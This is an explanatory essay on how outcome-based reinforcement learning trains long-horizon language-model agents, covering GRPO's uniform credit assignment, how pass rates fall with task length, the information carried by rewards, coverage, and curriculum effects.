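# Outcome rewards and long-horizon reinforcement learning: how the ease of judging a result affects what can be trained

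## How a reward trains a sequence of actions

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, something scores the result, and a training program adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This method needs only a way to recognise success, not the examples of the task done well that supervised learning needs, so in principle it can teach a system things that nobody has demonstrated to it.

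*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, roughly dates three stages in the method's spread through language models. Developers began rewarding answers that people preferred in 2022, correct answers to mathematics and programming problems in 2023, and agents in 2024. Agents are models that work through a task by running commands, browsing the web or calling other programs. An agent may take hundreds of actions before its work can be scored. It is still an open question how much an agent can learn from a reward that comes so late, and whether a result that is easy to judge makes up for the delay.

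### One attempt at a task

A coding agent might receive a bug report from a software project, read files, edit them, run programs, and submit a patch (a set of changes to the code) at its 50th step. Tests that the agent has never seen then run on the patched program. The reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained an agent of this kind in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, and their notation fits the example. At step t, the agent has a history hₜ, which consists of the bug report and every command so far with its output. The policy π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the agent chooses action aₜ after that history. Here the policy is the language model, and an action is a command that the model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A complete run, from bug report to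 submitted patch, is called a trajectory or rollout.

The horizon is the number of decisions between the start of the task and the reward, so it depends on what counts as a decision. In the example it is 50, counting each command as one decision. Zhang's survey cites a set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and about 131,000 tokens per task. Some of those tokens were presumably command output that the agent read and did not write, but the horizon is still far longer in tokens than in turns. Fifty turns is modest by current standards. *SWE-MILE* (2026), a study of coding agents, allows up to 200 turns in one training configuration and 500 in another.

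The return from a step is the sum of all rewards from that step onwards. If the only reward comes at the end and is not discounted for delay, the return is the same from step 1 as from step 49.

The value function V(h) is the agent's expected return from history h. When the reward is 1 or 0, this is the chance that the attempt will pass. Suppose the agent fixes this bug in 25% of its attempts, and at step 3 it opens one of two files, each half of the time. Opening the file with the bug raises the chance of passing to 40%, and opening the other file lowers it to 10%. The advantage of an action is the expected return after the action minus the value before it, so opening the right file has an advantage of +0.15 and opening the wrong one −0.15. An action that doesn't affect the result, such as listing the same directory twice, has an advantage of zero.

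### From the reward to an update

Training changes the model's parameters so as to raise J, the expected return. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction of the change. In the undiscounted form that suits the example, it reads:

∇J = E[ Σₜ A(hₜ, aₜ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

The term ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) is the direction to move the parameters to make action aₜ more likely after history hₜ. The advantage A sets the sign and size of the change, so that good actions become more likely and bad ones less likely. The sum runs over the 50 steps, and E is the average over the trajectories that the current policy produces.

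Nobody knows the true advantages. REINFORCE, a method from 1992, runs an attempt and uses the return that it observes in place of the expected one. This is correct on average but very noisy, so trainers subtract a baseline b, a number that does not depend on the action chosen. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give the standard reason why the subtraction does no harm. The probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, so

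Σₐ π(a | h) · ∇ log π(a | h) = Σₐ ∇π(a | h) = ∇1 = 0

and any multiple b of this sum is also zero. The baseline leaves the average update where it was and can reduce the scatter around it.

Methods differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the usual choice, trains a second model, the critic, to estimate the value function at every step. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the critic. It runs the same task G times and compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

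Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update for that task is then, leaving aside some safeguards,

(1/G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ · Σₜ ∇ log π(aᵢ,ₜ | hᵢ,ₜ)

Aᵢ is outside the inner sum and is indexed only by attempt, so it has the same value at every step of an attempt. The safeguards limit how far one update can move the policy ("clipping") and, in many versions, penalize the policy for drifting away from a reference model.

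### Eight attempts, two passes

If the agent tries to fix the bug eight times and two attempts pass, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each passing attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight values sum to zero, apart from rounding.

Here is what that means inside two of the attempts:

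| Attempt | Step | What the agent did | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (passed) | 3 | Opened the file with the bug | +1.73 |
| 1 (passed) | 4–20 | Read an unrelated part of the program | +1.73 |
| 1 (passed) | 31 | Wrote the fix | +1.73 |
| 5 (failed) | 3 | Opened the file with the bug | −0.58 |
| 5 (failed) | 31 | Wrote a change that broke another function | −0.58 |

The 17 wasted steps of attempt 1 get the same credit as the fix. Opening the right file gets +1.73 in one attempt and −0.58 in the other, although it was the same good decision both times. Mishra and colleagues prove that every action in an attempt gets equal credit whenever a task has a single undiscounted reward at the end. Their version of GRPO subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, which changes the values to +0.75 and −0.25 but still gives every action in an attempt the same value. Clipping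 can make the update for one token larger or smaller than for the next, but as *Self-Credit* (2026) points out, that variation does not reflect how much each action contributed to the outcome. Working out which actions caused a success or a failure is called credit assignment, and GRPO does not attempt it within a trajectory.

It can look odd that such a rule trains anything. The explanation is in the averages. Take the simpler credits of +0.75 for a pass and −0.25 for a failure, and look only at attempts in which the agent opened the right file at step 3. Of these, 40% pass, so the average credit for opening the right file is 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25 = +0.15. That is exactly its true advantage. For the wrong file the same sum gives −0.15. Attempts in which the agent listed a directory twice pass at the usual 25%, and there the credits cancel to zero. (When the baseline is the mean of the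 group itself, all these averages shrink by a factor of 7/8, which a slightly higher learning rate makes up for.)

So the credit is wrong for nearly every individual step but right on average. Mishra and colleagues call the uniform credit a "credit assignment failure", which is too strong if it suggests that the method learns the wrong lesson from a correct final reward. The method does need more attempts, because a difference of 0.15 has to emerge from individual credits that jump between +0.75 and −0.25, while the 49 other steps add noise.

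Bay and Yearick (2026) calculate the size of the whole update in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. If k of G attempts pass, GRPO moves the model from the average failing attempt towards the average passing one, and it multiplies that direction by √(k(G − k)) / G. For two passes in eight, the multiplier is 0.433. It peaks at 0.5 when four pass and is zero when none or all pass, so the model learns nothing from a group of eight failures, however good the tests are. On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick estimate that the attempts all pass or all fail in 44% of groups of eight.

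### Rewards for results and rewards for steps

The coding agent receives an outcome reward, which is given once, at the end, and depends only on the result. A process reward is given for individual steps along the way. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a form of GRPO that uses process rewards, in which the credit at a given point is the sum of the normalised rewards for the reasoning steps that follow. Steps 3 and 31 of the same attempt can then receive different credit, even of opposite sign.

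PPO can give steps different amounts of credit from a single outcome reward, because its critic estimates the chance of success after each step. If opening the right file raises that estimate from 0.25 to 0.40, the step immediately gets about +0.15 credit, even in an attempt that later fails. The uniform credit in the table comes from combining an outcome reward with one baseline for the whole attempt. PPO's approach requires a critic that can accurately judge half-finished work.

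Process rewards run into the same difficulty, because judging whether an intermediate step was good is often harder than running the tests at the end. Zhang examined 42 credit assignment methods in full, and 32 of them explicitly addressed the problem that the correctness of intermediate steps could not be judged directly, or could be judged only through a proxy.

### Easy to judge, rarely rewarded

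Discussions of "verifiable" tasks often conflate three properties that can vary separately: whether anything can judge the result, how often a reward arrives, and how accurate the judgement is.

*Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) defines a domain as verifiable if there is a procedure that takes a problem and a proposed solution, always finishes, and returns 1 if the solution is valid and 0 if it is not. A program that checks formal mathematical proofs is one such procedure. Whatever does the judging, whether a program, a model or a person, is called the verifier, and training a language model on tasks with automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Many tasks have no such procedure. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that where people irreducibly disagree about the right answer, no fixed verifier can be perfectly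 accurate. For many other tasks, a verifier might be possible but nobody has written one. According to *Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating verifiers automatically, this is normal for tasks collected from real-world use.

How often a reward arrives is separate from how easy the result is to judge. The coding agent's verifier runs without human help, but the agent receives only one number for 50 decisions, so its reward is sparse even though the result is easy to judge. A reward can also be sparse because the pass rate (the share of attempts that succeed) is so low that nearly every final number is zero. Conversely, a reward can be dense when the result is hard to judge. For example, a language model could grade every sentence of an essay, even though there is no agreed standard for a good sentence.

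Accuracy does not follow from either of the others. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited the tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of bug-fixing tasks for training. Their baseline training set was a sample of these tasks. Of the tasks in it that their base model never solved, 74% had a test that rejected correct fixes. The pass rate alone does not distinguish such tasks from hard tasks with accurate tests.

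### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei makes a well-known version of the claim that ease of judging makes a task trainable in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). He starts by observing that some tasks, such as solving a Sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of language models as checkers, provides some support for this pattern. The models' accuracy as checkers was high relative to their accuracy as solvers on Sudoku, a standard logic puzzle called 3SAT and two sets of mathematics problems. Wei adds that people can create the asymmetry by preparing an answer key or a set of tests in advance, as with the coding agent's tests.

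From there Wei moves to what he calls verifier's law. The ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalability: many checks can run at the same time.
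4. Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Graded reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

The coding agent does well on some of these. Scalability is largely a matter of engineering. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that the developers of the coding model Qwen3-Coder trained it across 20,000 environments in parallel. Controlling noise takes more care. Golubev and colleagues ran their tests up to 50 times and threw out tasks whose results changed from run to run. The agent has no graded reward, since a patch either passes or fails. For benchmarks of this kind, Wei suggests averaging the right-or-wrong results over many problems. This gives a model a graded score, but it does not rank eight failed attempts at one bug, which GRPO would need in order to learn from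 them.

Wei gives three reasons to believe the law. Most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify, and AI systems have so far solved them. Networks learn most when training can take many steps, each with a strong signal. And AlphaEvolve, a Google system that he describes as a clever form of guess-and-check, has produced new results on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons.

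The argument from benchmarks is weak because, as Wei notes, a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would be unlikely to become popular. If nearly all benchmarks are easy to verify, the solved ones will be too, whether or not verifiability helped solve them. AlphaEvolve is a better example, but the hexagon problem meets all five conditions, including the graded reward that a pass-or-fail test lacks. Even a poor packing has a size that can be measured, and a slightly better one has a smaller size.

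Of the three arguments, long tasks most weaken the one about learning signal. Wei's five conditions don't include task length, so a bug that takes 5 steps to fix and one that takes 500 would score the same if their tests were equally good. But the longer task yields fewer finished attempts per hour and spreads each test result over a hundred times as many decisions. Greater length therefore worsens both parts of "many steps with a strong signal", even when verifiability stays the same.

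Wei's law is better treated as a rule of thumb. He does not define a scale for verifiability or ease of training, so "proportional" cannot be meant literally, and he offers no measurements. The second half of the law is also hard to refute, because anyone can say that an unsolved task was impossible to solve. The testable part is that, other things being equal, a task with a better verifier should be easier to train, and this should remain true as the task gets longer.

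### What could count as evidence

Three kinds of work bear on that core, and each leaves different questions open. Mathematical theory can establish what follows from stated assumptions. The result about uniform credit needs no experiment because it holds for any model and any task that fits the definitions. Theorems can also establish how many attempts a learner needs as the horizon grows, but such results often concern the worst case and don't show how close a real software project comes to it. Researchers have to measure how often a pretrained model already succeeds and how many of its 50 steps matter.

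After the audit of SWE-Gym, Zhang and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which they trained the same 9-billion-parameter base model on sets of 512 tasks from the original and audited data. They matched the sets for difficulty and repeated every run with three random seeds, so any difference in results could be attributed mainly to the quality of the tests. Each run lasted only 80 training steps on one small model, so the results may not hold for models many times larger. A similar experiment could test verifier's law over long horizons by keeping the verifier the same and lengthening the task, or by keeping the task the same and changing how often a reward arrives.

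Records of large training runs usually include no comparison run. Golubev and colleagues raised a 72-billion-parameter model's score from 11% to 39% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened set of real bug reports, using a pass-or-fail test result as the main reward. This is good evidence that an outcome reward can train an agent over dozens of steps, but poor evidence about why the training worked. About a third of the gain came before any reinforcement learning, when they fine-tuned the model on 6,548 of its own successful trajectories. During the reinforcement learning, they also penalised overlong attempts, doubled both the maximum number of turns and the length of text the model could take in, and removed tasks that the agent solved too often or never. Teams also have little reason to write up runs in which the agent never learned, and no single record can correct for that omission.

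## Theory: how the outcome signal weakens as tasks get longer

The coding agent of the last section fixes its bug in a quarter of its attempts, which gives a pass-or-fail reward plenty to work with. On a longer task with equally good tests, the same agent might never pass. To see why, treat a task as a chain of H steps that must all succeed, each with probability q and independently of the others. The pass rate is then

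p = q^H

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 100 steps without an error in about 37% of its attempts. One that gets 90% right does so about once in 38,000 attempts.

A pass rate of 25% over 50 steps corresponds to q ≈ 0.973, or an error in 2.7% of steps. At the same reliability, a 500-step task has a pass rate of 0.25¹⁰, about one in a million. To get back to 25%, the agent would have to cut its error rate tenfold, to about 0.28% of steps. This is because q^H is close to exp(−eH) for a small error rate e, so the pass rate depends only on the product of error rate and length. An agent could plausibly become that reliable, but outcome-based training improves it by reinforcing attempts that pass, and here almost none do.

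### What the formula leaves out

The biggest omission is recovery from errors. Suppose an agent makes an error in 10% of its steps but repairs nine out of ten of them without taking extra steps. Only 1% of its steps do lasting damage, so its pass rate over 100 steps is 37% instead of one in 38,000. A coding agent that runs its own tests as it goes works somewhat like this.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. The task has two separate chains of linked points. The model starts on one chain and must find its end, naming one point at a time. The paper proves that a policy can mostly step backward, occasionally step forward, almost never jump to the other chain, and still earn a reward arbitrarily close to 1. Most of its steps are wrong, but it can recover from any of them except a jump. So the H in q^H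 should be the number of times the agent could make an error it cannot undo, which may be far smaller than its number of steps.

Reliability also varies between tasks. An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right on half of its tasks and 80.1% on the other half averages 90%, yet it passes about 45% of its 100-step tasks, nearly all of them from the first half. Dependence between steps can also lower the pass rate, for example when a wrong assumption at step 3 spoils everything that follows. So q^H is a poor forecast of any particular agent's pass rate. But as long as each additional step adds a fixed risk of an unrecoverable error, the pass rate still falls exponentially with length.

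### Groups with nothing to compare

Since GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all attempts fail or all pass, a low pass rate does more damage than the average reward suggests. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the number of passes in a group of G independent attempts as binomial, which makes the chance of such a group (1 − p)^G + p^G. For eight attempts this gives:

| Pass rate | All eight fail | All eight pass | No gradient |
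| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | under 0.01% | 99.2% |
| 1% | 92.3% | under 0.01% | 92.3% |
| 10% | 43.0% | under 0.01% | 43.0% |
| 25% | 10.0% | under 0.01% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 90% | under 0.01% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| 99% | under 0.01% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

The table is symmetrical, but a group of eight failures matters more than a group of eight passes. Both waste computing time, but the failures are on a task the agent still has to learn. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the term "dead zone" for problems on which essentially every attempt in a group fails. At a pass rate of one in a million, only about one group of eight in 125,000 contains a pass. Larger groups help but take more computing time, and even at a pass rate of 1%, a group of 64 attempts has a 53% chance of containing no pass.

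When only one of eight attempts passes, it gets a credit of √7 ≈ +2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) explains that such an update is very noisy because the part that pushes the model towards success comes from one trajectory, with no other successes to average it with. If that attempt included 17 wasted steps, the update reinforces those too, and later groups will rarely contain a second pass to correct the mistake.

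Changing the baseline would not solve this. A method that compares rewards with a fixed value, such as 0.1, does produce an update from eight failures, but the update pushes the model away from all eight alike and does not indicate which other attempts might succeed.

There is some evidence that these groups matter in practice. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation, across training checkpoints, between the share of problems with no correct attempt and performance (r = −0.86). But a weaker model would have more such problems and lower scores anyway, so the correlation doesn't establish that the empty groups caused the lower performance.

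### How much information a reward carries

A more general version of the difficulty doesn't depend on GRPO. Information theory measures what an observation teaches in bits: an event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a surprising event carries more than an expected one. Averaged over passes and failures, a pass-or-fail reward carries at most the binary entropy of the pass rate:

h(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

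A pass/fail reward gives, on average, 1 bit of information per attempt at a pass rate of 50%, 0.81 bits at 25% and about 0.08 bits at 1%. This amount depends only on the pass rate, so an attempt with 500 steps yields no more information than an attempt with five if both pass equally often.

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares this ceiling with the information a model gains in pretraining, the earlier stage in which it learns to predict the next token of a vast body of text. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, and Ord estimates that a model well into pretraining still gains about 3 bits from each token. A reasoning model that writes more than 10,000 tokens before its reward gains less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guesses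 that an agent outputs a million tokens per attempt, so it gains less than a millionth of a bit per token. Overall, he estimates that RL provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining does.

Ord's figures combine the effects of longer attempts and a lower pass rate. If the coding agent keeps its 25% pass rate as its task grows from 50 steps to 500, each attempt still yields up to 0.81 bits but takes about ten times as much compute, so the information per step falls tenfold. Training then needs more compute but remains feasible. If the agent's reliability per step stays the same instead, the pass rate drops to one in a million and an attempt yields about 0.00002 bits. The information per step falls nearly 400,000-fold, almost entirely because of the lower pass rate.

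The contrast with supervised learning is greatest when the model knows nothing about the answer. A model with no idea which of 100,000 tokens comes next gains 16.6 bits when a trainer shows it the right one. If it can only guess and find out whether it was right, it gains about 0.0002 bits per guess on average, and it needs some 300,000 guesses for a 95% chance of being right at least once. The gap narrows as the guesses improve, but learning whether a guess was right can never carry more information than learning the answer.

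The argument sometimes relies on a further, shaky assumption that every tenfold rise in the pass rate takes the same amount of computation. If so, most of training would take place at pass rates so low that the reward carries almost no information. But scaling laws describe how a model's prediction error falls with more computation, and the pass rate on a long task need not follow the same curve.

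A rare success can be much more informative than the average reward. In an exchange that *sft v rl* (2025) reproduces, the researcher Rishabh Agarwal argues that one bit confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change a model more than one bit confirming a one-in-ten solution. In the terms above, the first success carries about 20 bits and the second about 3.3. This is compatible with the entropy formula, which also counts the million or so failures that the model had to produce on the way. But GRPO with eight attempts gives a lone success the same +2.65 in both cases.

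### Whether a few bits are enough

Outcome rewards seem to carry little information, so their results need explaining. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts at most one bit per attempt and arrives at 5.3 million bits, about two-thirds of a megabyte, for the entire training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. That model learned to write long chains of reasoning from outcome rewards, so either the count is misleading or the model needed very little information to learn this.

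The usual reply to Ord is that a bit of information from a reward is more useful than a bit from pretraining. Most of what a model learns in pretraining has nothing to do with fixing bugs, for example, while all the information in an accurate reward for that task does. Ord concedes much of this, noting that his figures are upper limits and that much of the text on the internet has little value.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) make the reply more precise in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Features of an attempt that affect the reward correlate with it, so their effect on training adds up over many fresh attempts, while the effect of unrelated features cancels out. The same averaging lets GRPO work even though it gives every token in an attempt the same credit. In supervised fine-tuning, no reward separates the useful features of a worked solution from the rest, so the model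 has to imitate its incidental wording along with its method. If this is right, reinforcement learning should be able to work with a much smaller change to the model than supervised fine-tuning needs.

Thinking Machines tested a version of that prediction using LoRA, a technique that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. On mathematics problems with an outcome reward, even the smallest standard add-on, with about 3 million parameters for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, performed as well as training the whole model. Small add-ons had too little capacity for supervised training on large datasets.

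Morris and colleagues went much further, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, with only 13 trainable parameters, which take up 208 bits. Training with an outcome reward raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 parameters raised it to 83%.

Part of that gain may have come from something shallow, such as learning the expected answer format, because elsewhere in the paper the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before any training. The results on harder mathematics are more convincing. Training 13 parameters raised the average over six benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when all 7.6 billion were trained. Morris and colleagues also found that Llama models needed larger updates than Qwen models, and they suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Even when a small update is enough,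 training only a few parameters may not find it. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) reports that training a tiny number of parameters directly often gives worse results because the reward is sparse. Its researchers instead train a full-sized teacher first and then compress what it learned.

Even with these discounts, the experiments show that a few bits per attempt can produce a large improvement, but they show this only for models already close to the goal. A change of 208 bits could hardly contain a method for solving competition problems, so the model must have had the method beforehand, and training made it use the method more often. A model that lacks the method would need many more bits and would gain them more slowly because of its low pass rate. Ord's ceiling is correct, but how much it matters depends on how much the model has to change and how often it already succeeds.

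### Why pretraining decides where outcome rewards can start

Much therefore depends on the model's coverage before training, meaning how well its own attempts include those that a good policy would make. *TailSFT* (2026) estimates coverage with pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds. For a single task with pass rate p, this is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At a pass rate of 0.1%, pass@1,000 is about 63%, so a trainer who can run a thousand attempts per task can expect at least one success on most such tasks.

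*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested the role of coverage by taking models that differed in how likely they were to produce a particular quotation and rewarding only that quotation. The initial probability strongly affected whether training worked. Models without coverage, including an unmodified Qwen3-8B base model, did not learn at all, even though the check was trivial and error-free for every model. The task is artificial, but it shows that a perfect verifier has no effect on a behaviour that never occurs.

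It is less clear whether outcome rewards can teach a model anything that pretraining had not already made available. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises the evidence that they mostly cannot. Models trained on outcome rewards beat their base models when each gets a few attempts, but the base models often catch up when both get many. In experiments that varied the pretraining data, reinforcement learning tended to concentrate on patterns already present in that data.

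*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured how many questions models solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, before and after training on mathematics. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the number rose from 23 to 25 out of 30 for a Qwen model and fell from 20 to 18 for a Gemma model. Changes of two questions are hard to interpret, since a model that solves a question once per 1,024 attempts on average will fail every attempt in 37% of sets of 1,024.

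The result on CodeContests, a set of 377 programming problems, is more informative. Training on mathematics and code raised the Qwen model's success on a single attempt from 19.7% to 31.6%. However, the trained model never solved 22 problems that the base model had solved at least once, while it solved 12 that the base model had not. The reward made the model more reliable but slightly reduced the range of problems it solved. The 12 gains may reflect some new ability, or the base model may have been unlucky on those problems.

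A pass rate near zero on one task isn't necessarily permanent. A model trains on many tasks at once, and what it learns on an easy task can raise its pass rate on a harder one it has never solved.

### How easier tasks bring harder ones within reach

Huang, Wen and colleagues turn this idea into a theory in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (ICML, 2026). They claim that a mixture of tasks can produce a curriculum, an ordering of training tasks that usually runs from easy to hard, without anyone imposing it.

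Huang and colleagues use a simplified task that gives the model one of d possible starting states and a list of L operations to apply in order, somewhat like a list of card shuffles. The model writes down each intermediate state and earns a reward of 1 if the final state is right. It is a very small transformer with the ability to carry out any single operation built in. To chain the operations, it only has to learn where in the list to look at each step.

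The theory follows a margin Δ, which is the probability that the model writes the correct next state minus the probability that it writes some particular unrelated state. Once Δ is large enough relative to the remaining sources of error,

expected reward ≈ 1/d + (1 − 1/d) · Δ^L

learning signal ∝ Δ^L · (1 − Δ)

Δ^L is q^H in another form, 1/d is the chance of a lucky guess, and the factor 1 − Δ reflects the remaining room for improvement. The signal is strongest at Δ = L/(L + 1), which is 83% for a 5-step task and 98% for a 45-step one. The model therefore learns most from a long task when each step is already nearly perfect, and below that level the signal fades exponentially.

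Starting from the initial model, outcome rewards provably train the model on tasks up to a certain length C, which depends on how strongly the single-step skill is built in. On tasks more than twice that long, the initial reward is about 1/d and the gradient is exponentially small in L. Lucky guesses still earn reward, but they carry almost no information about where the model should have looked. Coverage therefore helps only if successes come from something like the right procedure.

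Suppose training mixes tasks of different lengths, starting at C, with each length R times the one before. All the tasks require the same skill of finding the right operation in a list, but longer lists make this harder because the model's attention spreads over more entries. At first, only the shortest tasks provide a signal. As the model improves on them, the factor 1 − Δ shrinks and their signal fades, while the margin on the next length rises and its signal grows. If the second signal appears before the first disappears, training moves smoothly to the longer tasks, which Huang and colleagues call a relay.

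If the next length is too far away, the model must become almost perfect on the shorter tasks before the longer ones respond. The shorter tasks still sharpen the skill during this time, but very slowly, and the reward on the longer ones stays flat for a long stretch before it suddenly jumps. Leaving out a shared multiplier and logarithmic factors, the theory gives these waiting times between one length and the next:

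- at most d^(CR/(C + R) − 1) when R is a moderate constant
- about d^(C − 1) when R grows large

If C were 6, for example, the exponent would be at most 0.5 for tasks that double in length, at most 1 for tasks that triple, and 5 for very large gaps. With a hundred states, the factor would be 10 at an exponent of 0.5 and 10 billion at an exponent of 5.

A small simulation with 96 states followed the pattern. When trained on a single length, the model mastered 5 steps but barely improved on 15 or 45. When trained on a mixture of 5, 15 and 45 steps, it learned each length in turn. On a mixture of 5 and 35 steps, the reward for 35 steps stayed near zero, even though 35 is less than 45, because the mixture had no intermediate length.

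Huang and colleagues then trained real language models to multiply whole numbers, using GRPO with eight attempts per problem and a reward for an exactly correct product. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90% accuracy within 100 updates when trained on either 3-digit or 4-digit numbers, but stayed at zero for all 1,000 updates on 5-digit numbers. Qwen3-4B-Base, a larger and newer model with a better starting point, learned 4, 5 and 6 digits. This matters for Wei's verifier's law because a program can check a 5-digit multiplication as quickly and accurately as a 4-digit one, so ease of verification does not explain why the smaller model learned 4-digit but not 5-digit multiplication.

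Mixtures of lengths again did better when the gaps between lengths were small. In the closely spaced mixtures, accuracy on harder problems rose sharply soon after accuracy on the next easier ones. In the widely spaced mixtures, accuracy on the longest numbers in training stayed at zero. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both mixtures went up to 9 digits. The widely spaced one devoted a third of its problems to that length and the closely spaced one only a seventh, so more practice on the hard problems did not make up for the missing intermediate lengths. The larger model's two mixtures are harder to compare because one ended at 10 digits and the other at 18.

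Ran-Milo and colleagues prove a similar theorem for a chain-following task. If a fixed share of training examples starts within a few steps of the end, the model learns to follow the chain in time that grows with the square of the chain's length. If every example requires a long walk, the policy barely changes for an exponentially long time. Their positive theorem covers training sets that contain only very easy and very hard examples, with a gap in between. This can be reconciled with the need for a smooth rise in difficulty, because the long plateaus in the theory of Huang and colleagues also last only polynomial time. In both settings, easy examples reduce an impractically long training time to a polynomial one, and in Huang and colleagues' setting, spacing the difficulty levels evenly shortens it further.

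Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations and tested it on problems of complexity 15. Training only on problems of that complexity gave 52.9% accuracy. A uniform mixture of complexities from 1 to 15 gave 96.2%, and a mixture that stopped at 10 still gave 91.6%. They describe training without easy problems as failing entirely, which overstates the result given the 52.9% accuracy, but the mixtures did much better. Training only on very easy problems did not work.

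A deliberate schedule can have the same effect. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) proves, for another simplified task, that gradually increasing the depth of reasoning avoids the exponential complexity of training directly on the deepest problems.

All three theories concern tasks in which a long problem is a short one with more steps of the same kind. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that harder problems in practice may require rarer skills or arise in quite different contexts, and that their analysis does not cover planning or search. Multiplication fits the theory well, because a model that can multiply 4-digit numbers has most of the skills it needs to multiply 5-digit numbers. Software fits less well, because a 500-step project may depend on a design decision that no 50-step bug fix requires. Training on bug fixes, however evenly they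 increase in length, would then not raise the pass rate on the project.

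## Theory: whether rewards for each step are needed

Grading every step could make up for a weak final reward, but reliable step grades are hard to get. Theorists have asked how much a learner loses without them, and their results seem to contradict each other. Some prove that the learner loses little, while others prove that it may need exponentially more attempts.

### Learning from totals

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares two learners that learn only from a fixed set of recorded attempts. One gets a reward for every step, and the other gets only the total reward for each attempt. Both are meant to find a better policy than the one that produced the recordings.

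How well they can do depends on how well the recordings cover what the better policy would do. Write d(s, a) for the probability that a policy reaches state s and takes action a there. State-action coverage compares the new policy with the recording policy one step at a time:

C_sa = the largest value, over all steps, states and actions, of d_new(s, a) / d_rec(s, a)

Trajectory coverage compares complete attempts:

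C_traj = the largest value, over all trajectories τ, of d_new(τ) / d_rec(τ)

A low number means good coverage. A "state" here contains everything that matters for what happens next, like a chess position, which players can reach through many orders of moves.

C_traj can be far larger than C_sa. Suppose a task consists of pressing one of two buttons 50 times, and the state is the number of presses so far. The presses in the recordings are random, and the new policy always presses left. At each step, the new policy presses left twice as often as in the recordings, so C_sa is 2. But the chance that a recording consists of 50 left presses is 1 in 2⁵⁰, so C_traj is about 10¹⁵.

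The conventional view was that a learner with only totals is stuck with the larger number. Jia and colleagues prove that the smaller one is enough, using a simple procedure:

1. Split the recorded attempts into two halves.
2. On the first half, search a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards, added up along each attempt, come closest to the recorded totals (by least squares).
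3. Use that function to fill in a reward for every step in the second half.
4. Give the result to any learning method designed for step rewards.

If totals lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the fitted rewards misjudge a policy's expected return by at most about

H^(3/2) · √( C_sa · log(N/δ) / n )

where n is the number of recorded attempts and N is the number of candidate reward functions. To keep the error fixed, n has to grow with H³. A task ten times as long could therefore need a thousand times as many attempts, which is a lot, but far less than exponential growth would require.

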